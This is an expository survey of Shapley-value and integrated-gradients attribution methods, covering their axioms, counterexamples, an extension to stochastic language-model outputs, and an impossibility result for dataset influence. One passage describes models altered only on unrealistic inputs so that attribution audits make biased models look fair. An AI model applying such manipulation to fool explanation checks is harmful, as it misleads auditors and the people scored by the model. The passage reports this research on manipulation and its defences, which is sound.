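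Marginal and conditional Shapley values can agree even when features are dependent. Sarpong and Commey write that the two always differ when the features are not independent, but f = x₁ + x₂ with the copied coin flips is a counterexample. At (1, 1), both methods give each feature 1/2, because the model and the data are now both symmetric and both methods divide the same total. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses this same function and distribution to argue that conditional values can mislead. It is a poor example, since the attributions also agree at (0, 0), the only other input that occurs. The version with f = x₁ supports the argument much better.

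### Axioms for the function instead of the game

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the original uniqueness result is "inapplicable" to model explanation because there are so many Shapley values (a preprint had said "meaningless"). They propose stating the axioms for f itself and then finding which attribution method satisfies them.

The four familiar axioms are too weak for this. In a game, a player is either present or absent. A feature such as income can take any value in between, and infinitely many methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry when features are continuous. They differ in how they use the values of f between the baseline and the explained point. Sundararajan and Najmi take three further axioms from the literature on cost sharing:

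- **Affine scale invariance:** changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change any attribution, provided that the model, the explained point and the baseline all change accordingly. A model that reads temperatures should give the same attributions in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- **Demand monotonicity:** if f never falls when feature i rises, then raising the explained point's value of i, with everything else fixed, never lowers i's attribution.
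- **Proportionality:** if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, up to some technical conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi omit efficiency when they state this corollary, although the cost-sharing theorem behind it includes that axiom. Without efficiency, one could double every baseline Shapley attribution and still satisfy the other five axioms.

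The proof turns an explanation into two cost-sharing problems. In a cost-sharing problem, the baseline is zero, nobody's demand is negative, and the cost never falls when a demand rises. A model can violate all of these conditions. Affine scale invariance lets us meet the first two by shifting each feature so that its baseline is zero, then flipping its sign if the explained value is negative. To meet the third, we add to the model a linear function steep enough to make the sum rise everywhere. The model is then this sum minus the linear function, and both are valid cost functions. By linearity, the model's attributions are the cost shares for the sum minus those for the linear function. Friedman and Moulin (1999) had already proved that only one method, Shapley–Shubik, can produce those cost shares, and baseline Shapley extends it to arbitrary models.

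Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality selects integrated gradients instead. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explained point of (5, 1), the total to divide is 216. Proportionality requires a 5 to 1 split, so x₁ gets 180 and x₂ gets 36. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ 170, the average of the 125 it adds if it joins first and the 215 it adds if it joins second, and gives x₂ the remaining 46. Few people will have a firm opinion on which division is fairer, so choosing between these axioms is harder than deciding to accept the dummy axiom.

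This result improves on citing Shapley's theorem because its axioms are about the model being explained. But it only covers methods that take a model, a point to explain and a baseline as input. Conditional Shapley takes a data distribution instead of a baseline, so someone who believes that explanations should depend on the data rejects the framework itself, whatever they think of the axioms.

The theorem also doesn't determine the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows how a baseline of all zeros can go wrong in a linear model, because zero may have an arbitrary meaning, as it does for a feature that encodes gender. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it requires the baseline to be converted along with everything else, so 0 °C has to become 32 °F. Someone who uses all zeros under both codings has changed the baseline. With the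 average person as the baseline, the coding makes no difference, but a person of average height and weight then gets an attribution of zero for both, however heavily the model relies on them.

The freedom to choose a baseline is sometimes useful. An applicant who wants to know what she could change has no use for an attribution to her age. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with her age, which makes the attribution for age zero and divides the difference between her prediction and the baseline's among the features she can influence. If no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over many, which leads back to marginal Shapley.

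Averaging preserves dummy and linearity but not every monotonicity property. Suppose x₁ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, independently of x₂, and we want to explain a point with x₁ = 2. Under f = √x₁ + x₂, marginal Shapley attributes about 0.032 to x₁. Replacing √x₁ with x₁ makes the model steeper in x₁ everywhere in that range, but the attribution falls to exactly 0 because 2 is the average of the three values. Young's strong monotonicity still holds for the games, but the corresponding statement about the model's slope is false.

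### Conditional values on a real dataset

The most obvious way to compute conditional Shapley is to average over the matching rows in the training data, as described above. Each feature we add to S can only shrink the set of matching rows, and with continuous features the rows run out almost immediately.

The applicant in the earlier example scored 0.35 when the average was 0.60. Suppose the data records age in days and money to the penny, and nobody else in it has her age, her income or her debt. Whichever feature joins first, she is the only matching row, so v drops from 0.60 to 0.35 and the other two features add nothing. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets −0.083. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for any model, if every feature value of the explained point is unique in the data, all features get the same attribution. The explanation satisfies all of Shapley's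 axioms but contains no information about what the model does.

They tested the method on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. To predict how far the disease would progress in a year, they fitted a model with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only three features kept non-zero coefficients: body mass index (399), one of the serum measurements (291) and blood pressure (4.9). Conditional Shapley still gave non-zero attributions to the seven features the model does not use, while baseline Shapley gave them zero.

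Adding tiny noise to the data made all ten attributions identical for each patient, as the theorem predicts. One remedy is to count a row as a match if it is close enough to the patient on each feature in S. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, found that the attributions changed with the tolerance, and saw no principled way to choose one. The model explained only 35% of the variance, but this hardly matters because the attributions are supposed to describe the model, whether or not it predicts well.

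Conditional values can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose the data has three equally likely rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model is f = 100x₁ + x₂. If x₂ rises from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 1, the score rises from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of x₂ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x₂ = 0 guarantees that x₁ = 1 in this data, so learning that x₂ = 0 greatly raises the expected score. The marginal Shapley attribution of x₂ rises from −2/3 to 1/3.

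But one criticism of conditional Shapley is mistaken. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which it appears to violate linearity, because the attributions for a sum of two functions differ from the sums of their separate attributions. They get this result by treating each separate function as having only one feature and the sum as having two. If both features are included throughout, the attributions do add up, because conditional expectations and the Shapley value are both linear. The example actually shows that deleting an unused column from the data can change the attributions of the remaining columns. This probably also explains the large violations of linearity that they report for a pair of small decision trees.

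### Observing a value or setting it

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values with a distinction from the study of causality, between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Learning that an applicant lives in a certain postcode tells us something about her income, but her income stays the same if a clerk types a different postcode into the bank's form. Judea Pearl's *do-operator* expresses this distinction formally. E[Y | X₁ = x₁] is the average of Y among cases where we observe x₁, and E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the average of Y if we set X₁ to x₁.

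Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the model. The entered values cause the model's output, and we can change any of them without changing the others, however the true features affect one another. The expected output after setting the inputs in S to x_S is therefore E[f(x_S; X on the other features)], which is the marginal v(S).

Janzing and colleagues also stress that an intervention on x₁ leaves the relations among the other inputs unchanged. This is a reason to draw the missing values from a single row, as marginal Shapley does, rather than separately for each column, as QII does. They don't make this contrast, and they credit the QII paper with containing all their ideas, at least implicitly.

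Janzing and colleagues criticize the theory behind SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, found it hard to compute, and approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that v(S) should have been defined as the marginal expectation in the first place. They worried about later researchers who accepted the original definition and tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

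The causal argument is convincing as an account of what the program does with its inputs, but its conclusion depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know how a score responds to each field of the form needs marginal values, although these also depend on the program's output for forms that nobody would ever submit.

### Inputs that never occur

In the copied-coin example, the marginal calculation uses f(1, 0) and f(0, 1), although x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. For f = x₁ this seems harmless, because the formula gives both values. But nothing guarantees that a trained model gives sensible outputs at these points, because its training data included no such inputs.

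Consider a model that agrees with f = x₁ on (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), but returns 10 at (1, 0). Since (1, 0) never occurs in the data, the model matches the original on every input that does. But the marginal value of x₁ alone is now (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, and the attributions at (1, 1) become 2.75 and −2.25, which are strange for a model whose output is always 0 or 1 in practice. Conditional Shapley still gives (1/4, 1/4), because it never evaluates the model at (1, 0).

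In the same example, the models x₁ and x₂ also give identical outputs on all real inputs. Marginal Shapley assigns (1/2, 0) to the first and (0, 1/2) to the second, whereas conditional Shapley assigns both the same attributions. The main disagreement is over whether the attributions should differ. They should if an explanation is about the program, but not if it is about the decisions that people actually receive.

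*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls value functions that respect the data distribution, such as the conditional one, *on-manifold*, and those that don't, such as the baseline and marginal ones, *off-manifold*. The *data manifold* is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. With images, removing a feature often means painting a pixel black. If a classifier tends to label any picture full of random black pixels "dog", the explanation for a real picture of a dog may largely reflect that tendency.

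This also makes deception possible. Yeh and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who altered models only on unrealistic inputs. These models can still treat real people with bias while the attributions make the models look fair. Someone who checks only a model's accuracy on test data may not notice the change.

Conditional values avoid unrealistic inputs but are hard to estimate. Frye and colleagues (2020) train a second model to predict the first model's output from an input with some features hidden. Yeh and colleagues prove that if this second model fits its training data perfectly, its predictions are exactly the averages over matching rows. The problem of equal credit for unique values then returns. Strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting every detail of its data, can prevent this, but the attributions then depend on the regularisation. Another approach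 is to draw samples from an estimated distribution. According to Yeh and colleagues, this requires 10 to 100 model evaluations for every v(S), compared with one for most alternatives.

They also dispute that conditional values are safe from manipulation. Suppose one applicant in a thousand has a certain profession, and the bank changes the model's scores only for this group. The average score over all applicants barely changes. But when S contains profession and the explained applicant belongs to the group, v(S) is an average over that group alone, so it can change completely. This may not be a defect, because if the bank really treats people in this profession differently, an explanation for one of them should probably reflect that.

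### An attempt to combine the two

Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that depends on both the model and the data, and they derive it from axioms. Unlike Shapley's, their axioms concern the step from a model to a game. They require, for example, that v is linear in the model and that mixing two data distributions mixes the corresponding values of v. A robustness axiom requires that if two models differ substantially only where data are rare, their values of v must be close. The only value function that satisfies the whole list is

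v(S) = f(x_S; x′ on the other features) · p(x_S; x′ on the other features),

where p is the probability (or density) of the input in question. They call the resulting attributions *Joint Baseline Shapley*. It is baseline Shapley applied to the product f·p, so an unrealistic input counts for almost nothing.

In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on the Adult dataset of census records to hide its use of sex. The importance of sex then fell considerably under baseline, marginal and conditional Shapley, but hardly changed under the joint version. The joint version's stability is desirable if the fine-tuning changed the model only on rare inputs.

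However, the attributions no longer explain the model's output. They add up to f(x)·p(x) − f(x′)·p(x′), the difference in score times probability between the explained point x and the baseline x′. A model that gives everyone the same positive score can therefore have non-zero attributions because the explained point is more common than the baseline.

Joint Baseline Shapley also gives credit to the copied coin. With f = x₁ and a baseline of (0, 0), the mixed inputs have probability zero, so v is 0 for each feature alone and 1 · 1/2 for both together. The attributions at (1, 1) are therefore (1/4, 1/4). The model ignores x₂ but x₂ still receives credit, and the attributions sum to 1/2 although the output has risen by 1. The dummy axiom of Yeh and colleagues permits the credit to x₂ because it requires zero attribution only for a feature that affects neither the model nor the probability of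 the data. They acknowledge that their method violates the axioms of Sundararajan and Najmi, so it is more of a third option than a reconciliation of the other two.

The linearity axiom for distributions is also stronger than its name suggests, because it rules out conditional Shapley before the question of robustness arises. A conditional expectation divides by the probability of x_S, so it is not linear in the distribution. Someone who prefers conditional values has no obvious reason to accept the axiom.

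### When the output is random

All these value functions assume that the same input always produces the same output. A large language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines whether the axioms still hold when this happens.

Their features are parts of a prompt, so leaving a feature out simply means deleting it. In their experiment, the prompt lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely disease. They score each answer by converting it and the answer to the full prompt into vectors that represent their meaning, then measuring how similar the vectors are. A symptom is important if the answer changes a lot without it.

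The Shapley formula uses most values v(S) several times. If the program queries the language model again each time, efficiency can fail. The intermediate v(S) terms should cancel when we add up all the attributions, but a new answer may give a different number and leave a remainder. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it solves the problem. With ten features, this also reduces the number of answers needed from 10,240 to 1,024.

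Naudot and colleagues also consider two shortcuts. *Leave-one-out* deletes one feature at a time from the full prompt. A *sliding window* computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, while keeping all the others in the prompt, and then averages over the windows. Their verdicts are as follows:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | No | Yes | Yes |
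| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

They leave out linearity because they never add games together. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the attributions from stored answers stayed closest to those from fresh answers as the number of symptoms varied, and leave-one-out fluctuated the most. The tests cover one model and one dataset, and their standard of comparison is random.

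Naudot and colleagues explain that the "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy hold only in an "if observed" sense. For dummy, this means that a symptom gets zero attribution if adding it never changes any of the measured values. With random answers, this will almost never happen. If a prompt has a single symptom that has no effect on the distribution of answers, the program gets one answer with the symptom and one without it, and the two will often differ by chance, which gives the symptom a non-zero attribution. Storing the answers doesn't help, because the prompts with and without the symptom each have their own stored answer. As with the copied coin, the axiom holds for the game defined by the measured values but not for the model.

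Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make a language model look less random than it is. They also consider averaging several answers for each set, which reduces the noise but doesn't restore exact efficiency if the program draws a new batch every time. Storing one average for each set works better, because efficiency then holds exactly and the attribution of an irrelevant symptom approaches zero as the number of answers grows. With ten symptoms and 20 answers per set, explaining a single diagnosis takes 20,480 calls to the language model.

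## Which axioms lead to integrated gradients?

Baseline Shapley treats a feature as either present or missing, so it never uses the score an applicant would get with half her income. Such in-between values are easy to use with neural networks, because their software can quickly compute the *gradient* at any input. The gradient lists the model's slope ∂f/∂xᵢ for each feature i, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes and the others stay fixed.

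A linear model's slopes are its coefficients, which are the same at every input. People routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what the feature contributed. The obvious extension to networks is to multiply each feature's value by the network's slope with respect to that feature at the input being explained.

### Why the slope at one point is not enough

Suppose income x raises a bank's score f(x) only up to a ceiling, with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score rises from 0 to 1 as income rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. An applicant with an income of 2 is on the flat part, where the slope is 0, so this method attributes nothing to her income, even though income is the only feature and raised her score from 0 to 1.

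Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to motivate an axiom called *sensitivity*. It requires that if the explained point and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural inputs.

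Deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation also violate sensitivity. Both pass a signal backwards from the output to the features and discard it at any ReLU where it is negative. In the network f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. But both methods give x₂ zero attribution at every input, because x₂ can only lower the output and so its signal is always negative.

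### Two networks that compute the same function

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the flat-region problem by using differences over a large step instead of slopes. DeepLIFT, for example, compares each unit at the explained point with the same unit at the baseline. But both methods violate *implementation invariance*, which requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions.

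Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network f above with g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The two differ internally only when x₁ is below 1, and then both output 0, so they compute the same function. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. The attributions are:

| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

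In f, both features feed the outer ReLU, whose input rises by 2 while its output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves both contributions, from 3 to 1.5 for x₁ and from −1 to −0.5 for x₂. In g, only x₁ feeds the ReLU whose output rises less than its input, so the contribution of x₁ falls from 3 to 2 and that of x₂ stays at −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain that slopes obey the chain rule and ratios of finite differences do not, so the intermediate steps are irrelevant only for slopes. The inequality they print to show this is an equality, because the intermediate differences cancel when each unit has a single input. The chain rule can fail for finite differences only when a unit combines several inputs, as in the example.

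They argue for the axiom on the grounds that training from different starting points can produce the same function with different parameter values, and this difference shouldn't affect the explanation. An engineer who wants to know how a network does its calculation might disagree. Baseline Shapley satisfies the axiom automatically because it uses only the model's outputs.

### Adding up the slopes along a line

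Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the explained point x. Divide the line into m equal steps. In each step, feature i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m, and the output changes by roughly that amount times the slope. Credit feature i with these changes, add them up, and let m grow. The result is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the income example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so income gets 2 · 1/2 = 1, as it should.

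Several axioms follow from the formula. Linearity holds because the slopes of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their slopes. An unused feature has a slope of zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero. Implementation invariance holds because slopes depend only on the function. *Symmetry preservation* requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and the two have the same value in the baseline and the same value in the explained input. Two such features have equal values and equal slopes all along the line, so their attributions are equal.

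Sundararajan and colleagues call efficiency *completeness*. To prove that integrated gradients satisfies it, let h(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at time t. By the chain rule, h′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the same integral equals h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

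Completeness also helps check the computation. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference. If the total is further off, the user should add steps. By comparison, the random-order form of the Shapley value averages over 10,000! orders for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, where each pixel is a feature.

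The 2017 paper also states that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this isn't true of every attribution method, since a complete method could attribute the whole change in output to a feature that didn't change. Integrated gradients prevents this with the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for an unchanged feature. The same factor is a drawback for images, where the usual baseline is all black, because every black pixel gets zero attribution, even the pixels that make up a blackbird.

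The proof of completeness needs some care for networks because their slopes jump where a ReLU switches on. The 2017 paper assumes that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is not enough, using Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions with a limit on how fast they can change, which covers common networks, provided that f is differentiable at almost every point of the line.

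This last condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose a bank scores a couple on the higher of their two incomes, f = max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero. If the incomes are equal, f has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line, so the attribution is undefined. A program that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 still returns an attribution, but the result depends on how the code computes the maximum. All the credit goes to x₂ if the code uses ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ if it uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. So implementation invariance fails in practice at this input.

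Integrated gradients is also unstable when the incomes are nearly equal. With incomes of 1 and 1.01, it attributes the whole 1.01 to the second partner, while baseline Shapley attributes 0.50 to the first and 0.51 to the second. A tiny change in the incomes can shift all the credit under integrated gradients to the first partner. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max units, but not in models whose slopes change gradually.

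### The Aumann–Shapley rule

The formula comes from Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. In cost sharing, xᵢ is the amount of a service that user i demands, and f(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. The *Aumann–Shapley rule* charges each user, per unit demanded, the average marginal cost of that user's service as all demands grow from zero to their actual levels in fixed proportions. Each user's total charge equals the integrated gradient for xᵢ with a baseline of zero.

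Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can give different attributions for the same function. Let f = x₁²·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explained point of (1, 1), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients uses the straight line between the two points, which consists of the points (t, t). The slopes along it are 2x₁x₂ = 2t² for x₁ and x₁² = t² for x₂, and integrating them from t = 0 to t = 1 gives (2/3, 1/3). Under baseline Shapley, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the feature changed second gets the whole increase of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

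Sundararajan and Najmi connect the Shapley value to the Aumann–Shapley value by cutting each feature's change into m equal parts, treating every part as a separate player, and computing the Shapley value of this larger game. In the example, the attributions to the parts of x₁ sum to 2/3 − 1/(6m), which is 1/2 for m = 1, about 0.58 for m = 2 and 0.65 for m = 10, and approaches 2/3 as m grows. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) includes a proof that the Shapley value of the parts tends to the Aumann–Shapley value when the slopes are continuous.

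### What separates the two answers?

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley are both complete and linear, and both give zero to unused features. Symmetry preservation doesn't apply to x₁²·x₂, because swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the function. The methods differ because baseline Shapley uses only the outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where x₁²·x₂ and x₁·x₂ are equal, so it has to give both functions the same attributions.

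If x₁ is an income that can take any value, ignoring how the functions behave between the corners looks like a defect. But if both features are yes-or-no answers on a form, the two functions agree on every possible applicant. Integrated gradients still gives (2/3, 1/3) for one and (1/2, 1/2) for the other, because it uses gradients at inputs no applicant can have, such as a value of 1/2 for "has a steady job".

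*Symmetric monotonicity* is one axiom that leads to (2/3, 1/3). It extends Young's strong monotonicity to comparisons between different features. A feature's attribution per unit is its attribution divided by the amount the feature moved from its baseline. If, everywhere between the baseline and the explained point, the slope of f in feature i is at most the slope of g in feature j, then the attribution per unit of i in f must be at most that of j in g. A feature that has not moved gets zero.

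In the example, the slope of x₁²·x₂ in x₂ is x₁², which is also the slope of x₁³/3 in x₁. Since x₁³/3 doesn't depend on x₂, x₁ gets all of its output, which is 1/3 at (1, 1). By symmetric monotonicity, applied in both directions, x₂ must also get 1/3 for x₁²·x₂. Completeness leaves 2/3 for x₁.

Proportionality, which already separated the methods for (x₁ + x₂)³, gives the same result if we also require that attributions don't depend on the features' units. Take (λx₁ + μx₂)³ at (1, 1), for positive λ and μ. In units where the features have the values λ and μ, this is the cube of their sum, so the attribution of x₁ must be λ/(λ + μ) times the total (λ + μ)³, or λ³ + 2λ²μ + λμ². In the expanded cube, x₁²·x₂ has the coefficient 3λ²μ. By linearity, we can compare the terms in λ²μ. Three times the attribution of x₁ for x₁²·x₂ must equal 2, so the attribution is 2/3.

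These axioms do not make integrated gradients the more sensible method in every case. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score equal to the lower of two ratings, and an applicant has ratings of 1 and 3 against a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole score of 1 to the lower rating, while baseline Shapley credits 1/2 to each. (Sundararajan and Najmi use ratings of 5 and 1 and report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 each.) Crediting only the lower rating makes sense to someone who wants to know what is holding the score down. But the score would also fall to 0 if the higher rating returned to its baseline, so zero is a strange measure of that rating's contribution. The 2017 paper calls the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

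### What the 2017 paper left unproved

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that integrated gradients is unique. They first claimed that only *path methods* satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. A path method replaces the straight line with any path from the baseline to the explained point and adds up slope times movement along it. The paper does not prove the claim, but cites a 2004 cost-sharing theorem by Friedman.

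Baseline Shapley, an average of path methods, also satisfies these axioms. Each order of the features gives a path along the edges of a box that changes one feature at a time. The 2017 paper acknowledges that such averages satisfy its axioms, so the claim has to include them.

A deeper problem is that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when a demand rises and that shares are never negative. Models and their attributions satisfy neither condition. Lundstrom and colleagues show that without these conditions, attribution methods using paths that double back also satisfy the axioms.

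For example, let f = x₁·x₂, and consider a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first loops around the unit square. x₁ rises to 1, x₂ rises to 1, x₁ falls to 0, and x₂ falls to 0. Then x₁ rises to 1 again, followed by x₂. The output increases by 1 each time x₂ rises, decreases by 1 when x₁ falls, and doesn't change on the other steps, so the attributions are (−1, 2). They add up to 1, but x₁ gets a negative value even though raising it never lowers the output. No average of *monotone* paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction, could produce this result.

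The 2017 paper discusses only monotone paths, but its formal definition does not require paths to be monotone. If paths can double back, the loop is also a path method, and the claim is unproved rather than false. In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method with these properties is an average of paths of some kind.

They repair the monotone version with an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative attributions if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their explained values. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. Sundararajan and Najmi's derivation of integrated gradients from proportionality also treats attributions as cost shares without ensuring that they are non-negative, and the same axiom closes this gap.

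The second step of the 2017 argument was a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The idea behind the proof is sound for paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For f = x₁·x₂, the two attributions are the areas under and above the path in the unit square, so they are unequal if the path bulges to only one side of the diagonal. If it bulges to both sides, the areas may be equal, but the attributions will differ for another symmetric function, one that changes only along a single bulge.

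However, symmetry preservation applies only to features that share both a baseline value and an explained value. Lerma and Lucas prove that a path must keep such features equal but need not otherwise be straight. They claim that their counterexample path is always monotone, but on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 3) it first takes x₁ below zero. One monotone counterexample has each feature complete the fraction t^(1+d) of its change by time t, where d is the size of that change. Features with equal changes then move together, so symmetry holds. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the path is the curve x₂ = 3x₁², and for f = x₁²·x₂ the attributions are (1.5, 1.5), while integrated gradients gives (2, 1).

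### Axiom lists that do single out the method

The curved path is flawed because its attributions depend on the units we choose. If we measure x₂ in units three times as large, x₂ runs from 0 to 1, the path becomes straight, and the attributions change to (2, 1). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses scale invariance to rule out all such paths. By changing units and zero points, we can turn any baseline into all zeros and any explained point that differs from it in every feature into all ones. Every path must therefore be a stretched copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. Symmetry preservation makes that path straight, so the others are straight too.

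Their paper has four lists of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies:

| Axioms | What excludes baseline Shapley |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry preservation, scale invariance, one monotone path instead of an average | The single path |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
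| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation | The rule for exponents |

The list of axioms with symmetric monotonicity is enough to single out integrated gradients for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. For networks with ReLU units, the list needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use slopes. The theorem about exponents also covers only analytic functions, although the attributions for a ReLU network are usually the limit of those for smooth approximations to it.

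Some of these axioms are more convincing than others. Using a single path takes less computation than averaging over many, but that is no reason to think its attributions are better. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the exponent rule with the example x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where they find an equal split naive, but the rule comes close to assuming the formula. They concede that proportionality seems more natural for costs than for models. Symmetric monotonicity is the most plausible as a principle about explanations, since it requires only that a feature with a uniformly smaller effect not get more credit per unit. But it relies on slopes between the baseline and the explained point, which mean little for yes-or-no features.

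Other researchers keep the path integral and change the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that axioms determine the formula once a suitable path is given, and treats the choice of path as the remaining question. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses shortest paths in a geometry that also depends on the model. Both papers prove that their methods preserve symmetry. But linearity generally fails when the path depends on the model, because the sum of two models can have a different path from either of them.

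## What can be asked of a dataset when the model cannot be queried?

Baseline Shapley needs the model's output for mixtures of the applicant and the baseline, and integrated gradients needs the model's slopes. Someone who has only a table of the bank's past decisions can compute neither. Datta and colleagues use such a table to measure how much each feature influenced the labels as a whole.

Each row of the table is a *profile*, which lists one *state* for every feature, such as "female, 35–44, English". An unknown classifier has labelled each profile. Every profile appears at most once, so the basic version ignores how common a profile is and cannot represent two applicants with the same profile but different labels. Some possible profiles may be missing from the table. A table is *full* if it contains them all. With two genders, three age bands and two languages, a full table has 12 profiles.

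### Shapley's axioms for a table

Datta and colleagues first carry over three of Shapley's axioms. The dummy axiom takes the dataset form given earlier, which looks only at pairs of rows that differ in one feature. Additivity now concerns two tables with the same profiles, whose labels we add row by row. Symmetry splits into two parts, which makes four conditions in all:

- **Feature symmetry:** renaming the features changes no influence. Each feature keeps its number under its new name.
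- **State symmetry:** renaming the states of a feature changes no influence. If a clerk recodes every "male" as "female" and every "female" as "male", and leaves the labels alone, all features keep their influence.

State symmetry, the new axiom, requires influence to stay the same when a feature's values are relabeled. This is hard to object to for gender, where the coding is arbitrary, but age bands have an order. A measure that satisfies the axiom can't use the fact that 18–24 is closer to 35–44 than to 55–64.

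### Why every influence is zero

An example shows that these axioms conflict. Suppose gender is the only feature and has two states. One bank approves only women and another approves only men. Swapping the names of the states turns the first bank's table into the second's, so by state symmetry gender has the same influence c in both. If we add the two banks' labels, both genders get 1, so gender is a dummy with influence 0. Additivity then requires c + c = 0, which gives gender no influence at either bank, even though it alone determines each bank's decisions.

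The general proof extends this to any full table. Take a feature i with k states.

**Step 1.** Consider a labelling that gives 1 to a single profile and 0 to all the others. Renaming states can turn that profile into any other. Because the table is full, the renaming only moves the 1 to a different row, so feature i has the same influence c wherever the 1 is.

**Step 2.** Suppose the label is 1 for every profile that matches a chosen profile on all features except possibly i, and 0 for the rest. There are k matching profiles. Changing i never changes the label, so i is a dummy and its influence is 0. This labelling is also the sum of k labellings from step 1, so by additivity the influence of i is k·c, and therefore c = 0.

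**Step 3.** Every labelling is a weighted sum of the labellings in step 1, and additivity extends to weighted sums with rational weights. The influence of i is therefore always zero.

The argument never uses feature symmetry, so state symmetry, dummy and additivity are enough to cause the collapse.

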